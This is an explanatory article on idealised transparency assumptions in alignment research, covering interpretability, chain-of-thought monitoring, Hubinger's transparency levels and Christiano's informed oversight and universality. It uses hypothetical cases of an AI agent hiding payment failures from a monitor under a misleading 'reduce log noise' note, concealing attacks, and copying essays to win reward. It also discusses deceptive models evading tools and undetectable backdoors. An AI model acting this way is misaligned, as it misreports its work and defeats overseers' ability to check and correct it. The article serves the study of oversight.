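# Idealised transparency assumptions in alignment research

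## Assuming a readable model first, then dropping the assumption

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Much of it concerns the *overseer*, meaning the person, team or assisted system that judges an AI system's outputs or reasoning and decides what to allow or reward. The overseer of a present-day system can see what the system does but has only partial means of finding out why. An *idealised transparency assumption* is the deliberately unrealistic assumption that the overseer can read the model's reasoning.

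Researchers assume a readable model in order to split a problem in two, not because they believe real models are readable. They first ask what an overseer who could read the model's reasoning should look for, and what it should do on finding it. Then they drop the assumption and ask how to get the same result from real neural networks. Physicists similarly solve a problem without friction before adding friction back, but they usually know how large the neglected force is, whereas nobody knows how much of the difficulty of alignment the readability assumption removes.

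### Why a trained network is hard to read

A neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a stored number, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function *f*. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ produces

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The stored numbers (the w's and b) are the network's *weights*. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The result a is an *activation*, which changes with every input. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, has billions of weights and computes new activations for each piece of text it reads or writes.

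Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it and record every activation, but the developer has no translation of these numbers into terms people understand. No programmer chose any particular weight for a purpose; training repeatedly adjusted all of them in whatever direction improved the outputs. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He contrasts them with ordinary software, where a video-game character speaks a line because somebody programmed it. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain at a precise level why it chose one word over another.

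Some units in a neural network stand for one thing. In early work on image networks, researchers found units that respond to cars and traced how a car unit draws on wheel units. In language models, however, most single units respond to many unrelated words and concepts, because the network represents more concepts than it has units. This is called superposition, and it means that an overseer who looks up one unit and finds the value 3.7 has learned almost nothing.

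A tidier format would not by itself make a model readable. A comment under the forum post *Goal: Understand Intelligence* describes a hypothetical learning algorithm that stores its knowledge as explicit statements such as "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". Each statement has a clear logical form, but a reader has no idea what it is about. If the system's goals refer to the same unlabelled entities, the reader cannot tell what the system is aiming at either.

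*Interpretability* research tries to supply the translation by using a network's weights and activations to explain what it computes. Amodei gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found that a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin. By 2025 they had traced only a small number of such pathways, by hand. In the long run, Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive.

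A language model also produces a *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This text is usually in ordinary language and is much easier to read. But it is an output of the same weights that produce the answer, and nothing guarantees that it reports the computation behind that answer.

### A patch that passes every test

Suppose a company's payment service occasionally drops a payment. An engineer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix the fault. The agent returns a patch that changes forty files and passes every test. One of its edits moves payment errors to a category that the monitoring system does not record. The note beside the edit reads "reduce log noise".

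An overseer who sees only the patch will probably approve it, because the tests pass, the repaired code looks reasonable, and engineers often reduce noisy logging. A more suspicious overseer could reject every patch that touches logging, but would then also reject legitimate cleanup.

Now suppose the overseer can read the agent's reasoning. The agent notes that the repaired code still drops about one payment in a thousand and that the tests are too short to show it. It expects the engineer to consider the job done, because errors in the new category will not reach the monitor. The overseer therefore rejects the patch, restores the logging and asks for a real repair. If the agent is still in training, the overseer also withholds the reward, since rewarding the patch would teach the agent to hide its failures. The overseer may well check the agent's earlier patches too.

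The overseer has learned two things from the reasoning. The first is that the fault is still in the code, which a longer test could also have revealed if anyone had thought to run it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2015) gives a good example of how easily testers can miss what matters. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a search procedure modelled on evolution to design an oscillating circuit. One design ignored the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Someone testing such designs on a simulated board, which included every feature they thought relevant but no radio, would have had no warning that the search could produce a circuit that depends on a nearby computer.

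The other thing is that the agent knew about the fault and changed the logging because of it. No test of the patch can establish this, because an agent that was tidying up in good faith and wrongly believed its repair had worked could have submitted the same forty files. The difference hardly matters when deciding what to do with this patch, since the code is equally bad either way, but it matters for what the overseer rewards and how far it trusts the next hundred patches.

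To make the same decision about a real agent, somebody has to build a tool that finds the computation that led to the logging edit among all the activations behind forty edited files. The tool has to express that computation in terms the overseer understands. Its account must describe what actually produced the edit, not just a plausible story, and must include the part about the monitor. The tool must also be practical to run on every patch the agent writes. The chain of thought is the easiest candidate to use. If the agent wrote there that the monitor would miss the errors, the overseer need only read it. If the agent wrote "reduce log noise" there, as it did in the note, the overseer still has only the patch and the note to go on.

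Dropping the assumption of perfect transparency introduces a further difficulty. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger gives his interpretation of how Olah expects interpretability to help. One use is to audit a model before release, so that developers can discard it and try again if they find it has learned something dangerous. Another is to give a model feedback on its process as well as its output. Olah and his co-authors had warned that this second use may produce a model that fools the overseer, because it is trained to look right in the overseer's interface. Perfect transparency rules this out by assumption. With a real tool, if the overseer penalises any plans to hide failures that the tool reveals, the agent may still make such plans in a form the tool doesn't show.

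### Doing the thinking on a Bayes net

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes recommended this approach to someone who wanted to understand intelligence well enough to build a system with an intelligible *world model* (its internal representation of how things stand and what would follow from its actions) and then place safety constraints on it. Byrnes replied that people don't need to wait for such a system, because they can assume that the world model is a Bayes net, or any other known format, and think about alignment under that assumption.

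A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for how probable each value of a variable is given the variables that point to it. A small one can represent the payment example with four variables: whether the fault strikes in the first week, whether logging is on, whether the monitor raises an alert, and whether the company keeps the patch. The fault and the logging setting point to the alert, and the alert points to the company's decision. Using invented numbers, suppose the fault strikes with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.05 if the agent repairs it. A fault triggers an alert with probability 0.9 if logging is on and never if it is off. The company keeps the patch unless it gets an alert. If the agent leaves the fault alone and logging on, the company keeps the patch with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The probabilities for the other plans are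 calculated in the same way.

| Plan | Fault strikes | Company keeps the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fault, logging on | 50% | 55% |
| Leave the fault, logging off | 50% | 100% |
| Repair the fault, logging on | 5% | 95.5% |
| Repair the fault, logging off | 5% | 100% |

An agent that ranks plans by whether the company keeps the patch will switch off the logging, after which repairing the fault gains it nothing. The remedy in this small world is to rank plans by the fault variable instead. We can work that out without knowing anything about neural networks, but applying it to a real network requires such knowledge, because nobody has labelled the fault variable and the network may not represent the fault as a single variable.

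Byrnes assumed a readable model mainly to show that certain obstacles do not depend on the model's format. His correspondent hoped to build a system that would not think about human psychology. Byrnes answered that people are part of the world, and that an algorithm that can learn about cars by looking at a street will learn about people the same way. A planner looking for a better solar cell could also use that knowledge, since influencing people is a way to get resources for more experiments. His correspondent also proposed limiting how many steps ahead the system searches. Byrnes objected that nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans begin, and that a dangerous plan may need fewer steps than the intended one. Another reason he preferred an existing format was that inventing a better one is research into making AI more capable, which he considers dangerous in itself.

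The correspondent, unpersuaded, replied that someone who understands a mechanism notices solutions that can't be seen from outside, and that limiting search depth gives more control than just limiting an opaque network's computing time. The two disagree about how much alignment work can be done without knowing the details. Byrnes's examples are persuasive as obstacles, but they do not show that every solution will be equally independent of format. *Transparency for Generalizing Alignment from Toy Models* comes close to claiming that at least some arguments are. It introduces a kind of model more transparent than today's networks and says its argument should apply to any system with highly transparent workings, including a neural network for which researchers had really good interpretability tools.

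### What different researchers hope to learn

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also works with Bayes nets. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that predicts what a camera will show, and ask how to train it to report things it knows that the camera does not reveal. They assume that the model makes its predictions by inference in a Bayes net. The overseer in their problem cannot read this net, but the researchers can, so they can state what an honest answer would consist of and how a proposed training method might produce a dishonest one.

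Christiano and colleagues concede that any real model will reason more messily. They argue that a model could work like this, at least in part, and that a good training method should not fail if it does. They see no reason why messiness would make honesty easier to train, though it might change the model size at which a method starts to fail. As a caricature, a method that works for tidy models of up to a billion parameters might work for messy ones of up to a trillion. They hope to find either a method that works on paper, and so deserves experiments, or a simple case in which every method they can think of fails. Searching for such cases is the core of Christiano's worst-case approach.

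*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by one ARC staff member, describes a different way to drop the assumption of a readable model. The aim is to estimate from a model's weights how often it would do something catastrophic, without waiting for an instance to turn up in testing. The estimate would be calculated, so nobody would have to read the model's reasoning. The plan is far from complete. One part of it is to identify the structure that training has put into the weights, and the author admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in that part.

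MIRI made a different simplification in 2015, asking what researchers could not solve even with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. It hoped to discover which basic concepts are missing. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth assumes excellent interpretability tools and asks what would still be left to do. He wants to eliminate one hard part of alignment, which he thinks other proposals only move around. Thane Ruthenis assumes less in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. His tools can read and edit an AI's world model, but its plans and values stay opaque. He argues that such tools would be enough, and then argues separately that they can be built, so his essay is the most literal use of the two-step approach among these.

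All of this work leaves two questions open. The first is which parts of alignment would be settled if an overseer could read the model. The second is whether the answer carries over to networks whose reasoning the overseer can read only in part, or only through a tool that may be wrong.

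## What it can mean for a model's reasoning to be readable

The overseer could read the agent's reasoning behind the payment patch only with a tool that met several requirements at once. A real tool may meet only some of them, so anyone using an argument that starts from "assume transparency" has to know which requirements the argument depends on.

Most senses of "readable" refer to properties of an *account* of the model's reasoning, which here means any description of the computation behind an output. An interpretability tool may produce the account from the model's activations, or the model may write it as a chain of thought.

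### From numbers to statements

*Access to the numbers* means the overseer can obtain every weight in the model and every activation behind the output in question. A developer has this access for its own models, but a customer who uses a model over the internet normally does not. An overseer with access can rerun the coding agent on the same task, or change an activation and see whether the logging edit disappears. But the overseer can't tell which activation to change just by looking at the numbers.

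An account is *legible* to a reader who can understand what each statement means and what would follow if it were true. The same account can be legible to one reader and not another. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* is about weaker models reading the reasoning of stronger ones, which may become common if developers use cheap models as monitors. A chain of thought that a specialist could follow may be useless to such a monitor.

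A chain of thought written in words can still be illegible, even when the answer that follows is coherent. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared 14 models. R1 and R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and QwQ, from Alibaba, often filled their chains of thought with nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, and then gave coherent answers. Claude models were notably more legible. All 14 models are now old, so the comparison is a poor guide to current ones.

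In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the more basic worry that a superhuman system may think in concepts that humans are not in a position to understand. If so, even a correct translation of every activation would not be legible to an unaided person.

### Faithful and complete accounts

The note beside the logging edit, "reduce log noise", is legible, but it does not explain the edit. An account is *faithful* if the causes it gives really did produce the output. A plausible or sincere account can still be unfaithful. An overseer can test an account by changing something it mentions. If the engineer tells the agent that the logs are already quiet and the agent still makes the same edit, then either noise was not the reason or some other reason was enough without it.

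The agent might instead really prefer quiet logs, and have made the edit partly for that reason and partly because it expected the monitor to miss the errors. "Reduce log noise" would then be faithful as far as it goes, but it would mislead the overseer just as badly. An account is *complete* if it omits nothing about the computation that would change the overseer's decision. Completeness therefore depends on the decision. An overseer who wants to know whether the patch will slow the service down needs a much shorter account than one who is deciding whether to reward the agent. Christiano's universality is more demanding, since it requires an overseer at least as well informed as any computation it oversees.

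Chris Olah has proposed three stricter tests of whether someone fully understands a network, none of which depends on any decision. One is to have a theory of every unit, such that the theories for one layer and the weights together imply the theories for the next. Another is to explain every weight. For example, in an image network, the weights from a wheel unit to a car unit should be positive only at the bottom of the image, because cars have wheels at the bottom. The third is to write the network's weights by hand, using only the theory, and get a network that works the same way, which would show that the theory left nothing out.

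Research on chains of thought uses weaker standards. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility and *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its final output. Coverage is close to completeness, but it serves a reader who wants to follow how the model solved a problem. A chain of thought could describe the dropped payment, the forty files and the tests clearly enough for an engineer to reproduce the patch without mentioning why the agent chose that error category. The paper separates its scores from faithfulness and does not test models that are trying to hide something.

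*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, accepts that a chain of thought does not represent a model's full computation, but notes that the same is true of any partial observation, such as the activations in one layer. It argues that most practical purposes depend on *monitorability* and do not require establishing faithfulness. Monitorability is roughly how well a monitor can use the observation to identify specific properties of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring chains of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

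This is a sensible standard for catching bad patches. If the agent mentions the monitor in half of the cases where it hides a failure, an overseer who reads its chain of thought can catch that half. The standard is less useful to an overseer who finds nothing wrong in a chain of thought and wants to conclude that the agent had no plan to hide a failure.

### Time to read, and training against the reader

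Suppose a tool produces a legible, faithful and complete account of the payment patch. It runs to 40,000 pages, and the sentence about the monitor is on page 31,000. The engineer wants an answer by the end of the day. An overseer has *time to read* if it can read as much of the account as the decision requires before the decision is due. A summary would help, but the overseer would have to know that the summary is also faithful and complete. The same goes for a report from an AI assistant that has read all 40,000 pages. Carlsmith also mentions that some functions networks compute may not be compressible into the kind of explanation interpretability researchers want. The shortest complete account would then be nearly as long as the computation itself.

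Suppose, though, that somebody finds a summary that works, and the developer then withholds reward whenever the summary mentions hiding a failure. The agent may learn to hide failures in ways that don't show up in the summary, a danger Olah and his co-authors warned of. Readability *survives training* if this cannot happen.

Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, calls a tool with this property robust to training. In his example, a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developer adds a training penalty that applies for as long as the tool shows this. If the tool is robust, a model that no longer appears to care about gold coins has really stopped caring about them. Nobody currently claims this for chains of thought. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls monitoring them a fragile capability that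 future development choices could easily destroy. It advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

Even with a robust tool, the overseer may lack *write access*, the ability to directly change what the model believes or aims at. Suppose the tool shows, correctly and every time, that the agent wants approval more than it wants working code. If the developer penalises this a thousand times and the tool correctly shows no change, the developer has identified the problem without being able to fix it.

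### Lookup tables, habits and very large world models

These definitions need care when a system's reasons are hard to locate. Many chess engines search ahead for most of the game but consult a stored table once only a few pieces remain. Programmers build the table in advance by working backwards from checkmate, and it lists the result of every such position with best play. Suppose the engine moves its rook because the table lists the move as a win in sixty moves. "The table lists this move as winning" is a legible, faithful and complete account of what the engine computed during the game. But it doesn't explain to a grandmaster why the move wins, because the computation that established the win took place when the programmers built the table.

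The account covers all the computation done during the game but not how the table was built, so a definition of completeness has to specify which computation the account covers. This matters for neural networks because training can store answers in the weights, much as the programmers stored results in the table. The chess table is harmless because anyone can check an entry by playing out the position. An overseer that can't check an answer stored in a network needs to know how training put it there.

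Habits raise a different problem because they can affect what a model does without appearing in its beliefs or aims. Suppose that during training the graders slightly preferred patches that produced shorter logs, and the agent now moves errors to the unrecorded category whenever it edits a logging file. It has no belief about the monitor, and the move serves none of its aims. An overseer who reads all of its beliefs and aims correctly finds no plan to hide anything, but approves a patch that hides the errors. If the overseer asks the agent for its reason, the agent may sincerely answer "reduce log noise", but this would be unfaithful because that aim didn't cause the move.

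A complete account must therefore include whatever inside the model produced the output, whether or not the model represents it as a reason. Assuming only that the overseer can read the model's thoughts is a weaker assumption. It may be enough against an agent that schemes, since scheming involves beliefs and plans, but not against one with bad habits, which the agent may not represent as reasons.

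A large world model can satisfy every definition of readability except time to read. For example, a model could divide the world up as people do, with a labelled entry for each kind of object that plainly states everything the model represents about it. If it held a billion statements, reading them all at one per second without sleeping would take almost 32 years. A random sample of a thousand statements would have a one in a million chance of including any particular one.

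The overseer can search the world model for everything about the payment monitor, but this makes the model usable only for questions somebody thinks to ask. The engineers who tested evolved circuits, for example, would have had no reason to search for a radio.

### Hubinger's levels of transparency

Hubinger arranges interpretability problems by what each would let a developer know. He calls transparency *best-case* if it comes from picking a piece of the model and understanding it. A best-case question is whether unit 10 in layer 8 detects cats. *Worst-case* transparency answers questions about the whole model, such as whether it contains a cat detector anywhere. In logical notation, the first question is about one named unit and the second is about all of them:

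is_cat_detector(neuron_8_10)

∃n is_cat_detector(n)

He also distinguishes between inspecting a finished model, understanding how training produced it, and having tools that stay accurate when the developer trains on their output. Finally, he treats *deceptive* models separately. He uses the term only for models that understand their training process and play along with it to look aligned, not for every model that can lie. Together these distinctions give eight levels, which he numbers roughly in order of difficulty.

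| | Some parts of the model | The whole model, if it is not deceptive | The whole model, even if it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the finished model | Level 1 | Level 4 | No separate level |
| Understand how training produced it | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Train on the tool's output and still get correct readings | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 8 |

Hubinger left this place empty deliberately. He suspects that an overseer can understand a deceptive model as a whole only by watching it develop, and so seeing it plan its evasion before it can carry it out.

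The grades of readability fit this grid fairly well. All the levels assume access to the numbers. Level 1 is a legible and faithful account of particular components, and Hubinger considered it the most tractable level in 2022. Completeness first appears at level 4. The chess table and the logging habit belong in the second row, because the overseer wants to know why training put them there. Olsson and colleagues made progress in that row when they discovered a point in training at which language models develop "induction heads", components that continue a pattern of the form A B … A with B.

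The third row is readability that survives training. Hubinger called progress on level 3 "essentially nonexistent" and suggested a first experiment. Some components of language models copy earlier text, and they tend to score high on a measure computed from the weights. Researchers could train a small model so that all its components score high on this measure, then check whether the model only copies or has found other operations that score just as well.

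No level covers how long a model takes to read. Hubinger treats this as a matter of scale and expects that reading any new model quickly would require substantial automation. No level covers write access either, but the third row comes close. If a tool still works after a model has been trained against it, the developer can train until the tool shows the wanted property and then trust the result. At level 8, developers could get any kind of model they could specify, but they would still have to decide which kind they wanted.

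Hubinger starts to believe at level 6 that solving alignment is "solidly within reach". Level 6 tools do not work on deceptive models, and he regards deception as the biggest problem, so his plan is to keep the model from becoming deceptive at all. The developer picks something that deception seems to require, such as planning far ahead, and uses the tools throughout training to make sure the model never acquires it. The method fails if a model can be deceptive without it. This may be true of planning far ahead, since a model that plans only a short way ahead might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave as if it planned much further.

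### Finding a fact and ruling one out

An overseer who finds the thought about the monitor among the agent's activations can act on it at once, however much of the agent remains unread. To conclude that there was no such thought, the overseer must have looked everywhere it could be and been able to recognise it in any form. Finding the thought takes only best-case transparency, while ruling it out takes worst-case transparency. Alignment needs the worst-case kind because, as Hubinger puts it, we need to know that no part of the model is dangerous, not just that a particular part is safe.

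A calculation with invented numbers shows how different the two tasks are. Suppose that one patch in ten involves a plan to hide a failure. A tool reads 70% of the computation behind each patch, recognises every such plan in the part it reads, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds a plan, the overseer is certain. If it finds nothing, the probability of a plan is still

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%

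A tool that reads 99% of the computation lowers this to about 0.1%, so it would still miss about ten plans in ten thousand patches.

These figures assume that plans are no more likely to be in the unread part than anywhere else. If the agent keeps all its plans there, the tool finds nothing whether or not a plan exists. A negative finding is then no evidence against a plan, and the probability of one stays at 10%, even for the tool that reads 99%. A positive finding would still be as informative as before.

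A deceptive model could bring this about without knowing how the tools work. Hubinger suggests that it might simply not think about deception very often, or decide to act aligned until something very strange happens and then reconsider everything. He compares this with people learning to think in ways that would fool a lie detector. He expects deceptive models to be harder to cope with than any level below 7, which makes the step to deceptive models harder than the step to worst-case transparency. They are hard mostly because finding no problem is no longer evidence that there is none, so the difficulty is still one of ruling things out. They also undermine levels 4 and 5, because a developer can rely on tools at those levels only if the model is not deceptive, and the tools cannot establish that.

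Checking every unit in turn would not be enough even for an honest model, because networks spread many of their concepts over several units, and a hundred units form about 10³⁰ combinations. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for certain kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even if the tester has all the weights. Access to the weights therefore gives no general guarantee of finding what is hidden in a model. The result concerns a human saboteur and rather special networks, so it doesn't show that ordinary training hides anything so well.

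Hubinger accepts that researchers might come to understand a whole model by reading it piece by piece, and could then check it directly. A helper network trained to imitate human interpreters might do most of the reading. This would work if the unread parts were much like the parts already read, but researchers may well have understood the easiest parts first. Hubinger thinks it more promising to develop level 3 tools and use them to train a model that is transparent everywhere. Carlsmith is doubtful about current methods for a similar reason. He thinks many methods that look for high-level patterns are poorly suited to showing that nothing important is missing, and that methods that try to reverse-engineer the network are very far from doing so.

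### Read access and write access

Carlsmith thinks the main problem in giving an AI safe motivations is that nobody can safely test how it behaves when it has a real chance to do something catastrophic. Developers have to predict this from tests in safe situations, which is much easier if they understand the AI's internal processes. Ideally, they could also intervene on those processes. He has called these abilities read access and write access, particularly when they concern the AI's motivations.

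Carlsmith assumes that write access requires read access, since it would be strange to be able to write something one can't read. Read access does not guarantee write access, as the example of the agent that keeps preferring approval to working code shows. Write access can also be narrow. Hubinger mentions *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which tries to find where a network stores a piece of knowledge, but only for knowledge that researchers can already elicit with a suitable input. Someone might therefore change one fact in a model without knowing what other facts it stores.

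A developer with read access but no write access can still audit a model and discard it if its aims are bad. But discarding enough models and training new ones selects for models whose bad aims the auditing tool misses, just as training on the tool's output would.

Being able to read one part of a model can also make up for being unable to read another. An agent that changes the logging to deceive the engineer must predict that the monitor will miss the errors. An overseer who can read the agent's predictions but not its aims will find that prediction and can ask why the agent needed it. Some researchers expect a model's beliefs to be easier to read than its aims, because the beliefs have to be good enough to predict ordinary objects such as potatoes and so probably resemble ours, whereas the aims could be anything.

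Many disagreements about whether "perfect interpretability" would solve alignment arise because people assume different kinds of access to the model, so both sides can be right. Someone who imagines an overseer with only read access to a finished model will say it would not, because the overseer may learn that the model is dangerous and have no way to change it. Someone who imagines tools that keep working through training, or full write access, will say it would solve everything except the choice of aims.

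Proposals differ in the access they assume. Amodei's "brain scan" gives incomplete read access, while Ruthenis assumes both read and write access, but only to the world model. An objection to one of these assumptions need not apply to the other.

In the table, each row adds one grade to those above it, with the logging patch as the example.

| Grade | What the overseer can now do | Closest of Hubinger's levels |
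|---|---|---|
| Access to the numbers | Rerun the agent and change activations to see whether the edit disappears | All levels presuppose it |
| Legibility | Understand an explanation of the edit, without knowing whether it is true | Part of level 1 |
| Faithfulness | Reject the patch because of a bad reason that the account mentions | Level 1 |
| Completeness | Conclude that there was no bad reason if the account mentions none | Level 4, or 7 for deceptive models |
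| Time to read | Reach that conclusion before the patch goes live, and for every patch | None |
| Readability that survives training | Penalise bad reasons without teaching the agent to hide them | Level 3 for parts of the model, 6 or 8 for all of it |
| Write access | Replace the agent's preference for approval with one for working code | None, though 8 comes close |

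## What an overseer would need to know

While choosing an output, a model can notice something that the overseer judging it misses. Paul Christiano calls this the *informed oversight problem*, and his original example is plagiarism. A developer wants an agent to write an original critical analysis, with a library for reference, and an overseer reads each essay and sets the reward. The agent finds a good analysis in an obscure book and submits it lightly reworded. The overseer may be much cleverer than the agent and able to write a better essay itself. But it doesn't know which book the agent used and can't search them all, so it rewards the essay as if it were original.

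In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders looks for rewards that make the agent always prefer some other action to one known to be forbidden, and applies the idea to this example. The developer can set any penalty for copying, however large, but it deters the agent only if the overseer has some chance of finding the book it copied from.

Arbital's encyclopaedia article *Informed oversight* gives other cases in which a solution is easy to produce and hard to check. In one, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits part of the grid. The overseer wants to reward partial grids that can be completed. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its solutions will mostly differ from the agent's. In another, the overseer wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but cannot tell which pictures contain them.

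A commenter on the article points out that these cases differ. The Sudoku agent can justify its answer by showing the rest of the grid, so the overseer need only reward it for doing so. With the pictures, a short proof can show that one is bad but not that one is good. Plagiarism is similar, because naming one book proves that the agent copied, but proving that it didn't requires searching the library. The overseer therefore needs the incriminating evidence, which the agent has good reason to withhold.

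Christiano has also used a more serious example, an agent that defends a computer system and gets a high reward when it looks as if nobody has attacked. The agent gets the same reward for concealing a successful attack as for preventing one. Giving the overseer all the data the agent sees may not be enough, because the agent may understand something in the data that the overseer doesn't. Training has taught the agent to reason well about attacks, and an overseer who studies the same data won't necessarily learn everything the agent learned.

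An obvious remedy is to show the overseer the agent's thoughts as well as its output. Arbital objects that the overseer would have to understand something about how the agent's mind is built, and would prefer a solution that assumes less. To make an idealised transparency assumption is to suppose that the overseer has this understanding. One can then ask how much the overseer must learn from the agent's thoughts before the rewards it gives can be trusted. Christiano answers that the overseer should be *universal*, meaning at least as well informed as any computation it oversees.

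### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

Christiano tries to make this precise in *Towards formalizing universality*, which gives a preliminary definition of a property he calls *ascription universality*. The definition compares the beliefs of a question-answering system A (here, the overseer) with the beliefs of a computation C (here, the model).

Christiano treats the overseer's answers to questions in some fixed language as its beliefs. If it answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, then it believes there probably are. This method would fail with a liar, or with a Spanish speaker questioned in English. But people who want to use the overseer's knowledge need that knowledge to appear in its answers, so the strict test is appropriate.

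An overseer can't establish what a model knows by asking it, because a model that hid a fact would seem ignorant of it. Christiano therefore credits the model with every belief that any reasonable procedure would ascribe to it. One procedure is to assume that the model has a goal and infer what it must believe. An observer who assumes that a chess program is trying to win may infer from its moves that it believes a certain line of play is won for black. Another procedure is to examine how the model's behaviour depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 when given the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, then it "knows" that 113327 is prime, even if nothing in the program resembles a statement about primes. An observer can also ascribe beliefs to part of a computation, or different beliefs to it under different conditions, such as when it answers questions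 differently in English and in Spanish.

These procedures can give conflicting results, and Christiano does not try to choose between them. The overseer has to do at least as well as all of them. The procedures serve only to define this standard, so nobody has to carry them out.

### When one set of beliefs dominates another

A better-informed overseer may still estimate some quantities less accurately than the model, because even a true fact can move an estimate the wrong way. Christiano therefore rejects as unachievable a definition of "better informed" that requires the overseer to be more accurate about every quantity. For example, an overseer who learns that a faulty patch has passed its tests will rightly become more confident in the patch. Its estimate is then worse than that of someone who never heard about the tests, although the overseer knows strictly more.

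Christiano's alternative is to bring in an observer and ask whose estimates the observer would adopt. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to the model. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the model's, from the observer's point of view, if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every X and every suitable Φ. X is any quantity that stays within fixed bounds. In the plagiarism example, X could be 1 if the agent copied the essay and 0 if it didn't, so that the expected value of X is the probability of copying. Φ is a piece of information about what the overseer and the model believe, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is therefore the observer's own estimate of X after learning Φ. On the right, 𝔼¹[X] is the overseer's estimate, and the outer 𝔼 is there because Φ may not reveal that estimate exactly, in which case the observer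 has to guess it. The two sides are equal if the observer, whatever it learns about the two sets of beliefs, ends up expecting what it expects the overseer to say.

Christiano counts information Φ as suitable only if it is simple to define and "open in the product topology". The second condition means roughly that whenever Φ is true, knowing a finite number of the estimates, each to within some margin, is enough to establish it. "The overseer's estimate is between 0.89 and 0.91" qualifies, but "the overseer's estimate is exactly 0.9" does not. He thinks some condition like this is the minimum needed to avoid paradoxes when X is about the estimates themselves. For example, X might be 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

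Suppose the observer learns that the probability of copying is about 0.9 according to the overseer and about 0.2 according to the model's own beliefs. The right side of the equation is 0.9. If the observer also expects 0.9, the equation holds in this case, and the observer is treating the model's beliefs as adding nothing to the overseer's. If the observer moves to 0.6, the equation fails. Assuming the observer would have accepted 0.9 before hearing about the model, this move shows that it thinks the model's beliefs contain information the overseer lacks.

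An overseer can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to extract some of what the model knows. For example, it might assign a 0.9 probability of copying to each of a hundred essays, of which the agent copied ninety. The model's own estimate is close to 1 for seventy-five of them, all of which the agent copied, and 0.2 for the other twenty-five, of which the agent copied fifteen. The overseer's 0.9 is right on average, but an observer who can see both estimates should assign 0.6 to those twenty-five, and the difference reflects the knowledge that the overseer failed to extract.

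Dominance requires the equation to hold for every quantity and every suitable piece of information, so one case isn't enough to establish it. The equation can also hold for one overseer and fail for another that gives identical answers. If one calculated its answers and the other had them written in from the start by a lucky guess, the observer may reasonably trust only the first.

No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, A[C], whose power grows with that of the computation C. The family is universal if, for every C, A[C]'s answers dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C. He hopes A[C] needs to be only slightly more powerful than C. He models this idea on the universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any other computer's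 program with only a modest loss of speed.

### From a universal overseer to actions worth endorsing

Christiano argues that if a universal overseer sets the agent's rewards, an observer should endorse what the agent does. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, again within fixed bounds. The argument has three premises.

- *Honest reward.* The reward for each action is the overseer's estimate of its true value, r(a) = 𝔼¹[U(a)].
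- *Reward-seeking choice.* The agent always picks the available action with the highest reward.
- *Universality.* The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's, from the observer's point of view.

Say the agent submits essay a₁ when it could have submitted a₂, and there was no tie. By the choice premise, a₁ has the higher reward, so by the reward premise 𝔼¹[U(a₁)] is greater than 𝔼¹[U(a₂)]. Call this fact Φ and let X be the difference in true value, U(a₁) − U(a₂). Universality then gives

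𝔼[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(a₁)] − 𝔼¹[U(a₂)] | Φ] > 0

The observer therefore expects the essay the agent chose to be better. Even if Φ also included anything the observer learns about the agent's own beliefs, such as that the agent considers a₁ a copy, the observer would still agree with the overseer.

Suppose an essay copied from a book reads slightly better than the agent's own. An overseer who doesn't know about the book gives the copy a reward of 0.8 and the agent's own essay 0.7 (these numbers are invented), so the agent submits the copy. A universal overseer knows about the book because the agent does. It gives the copy 0.1, so the agent submits its own essay.

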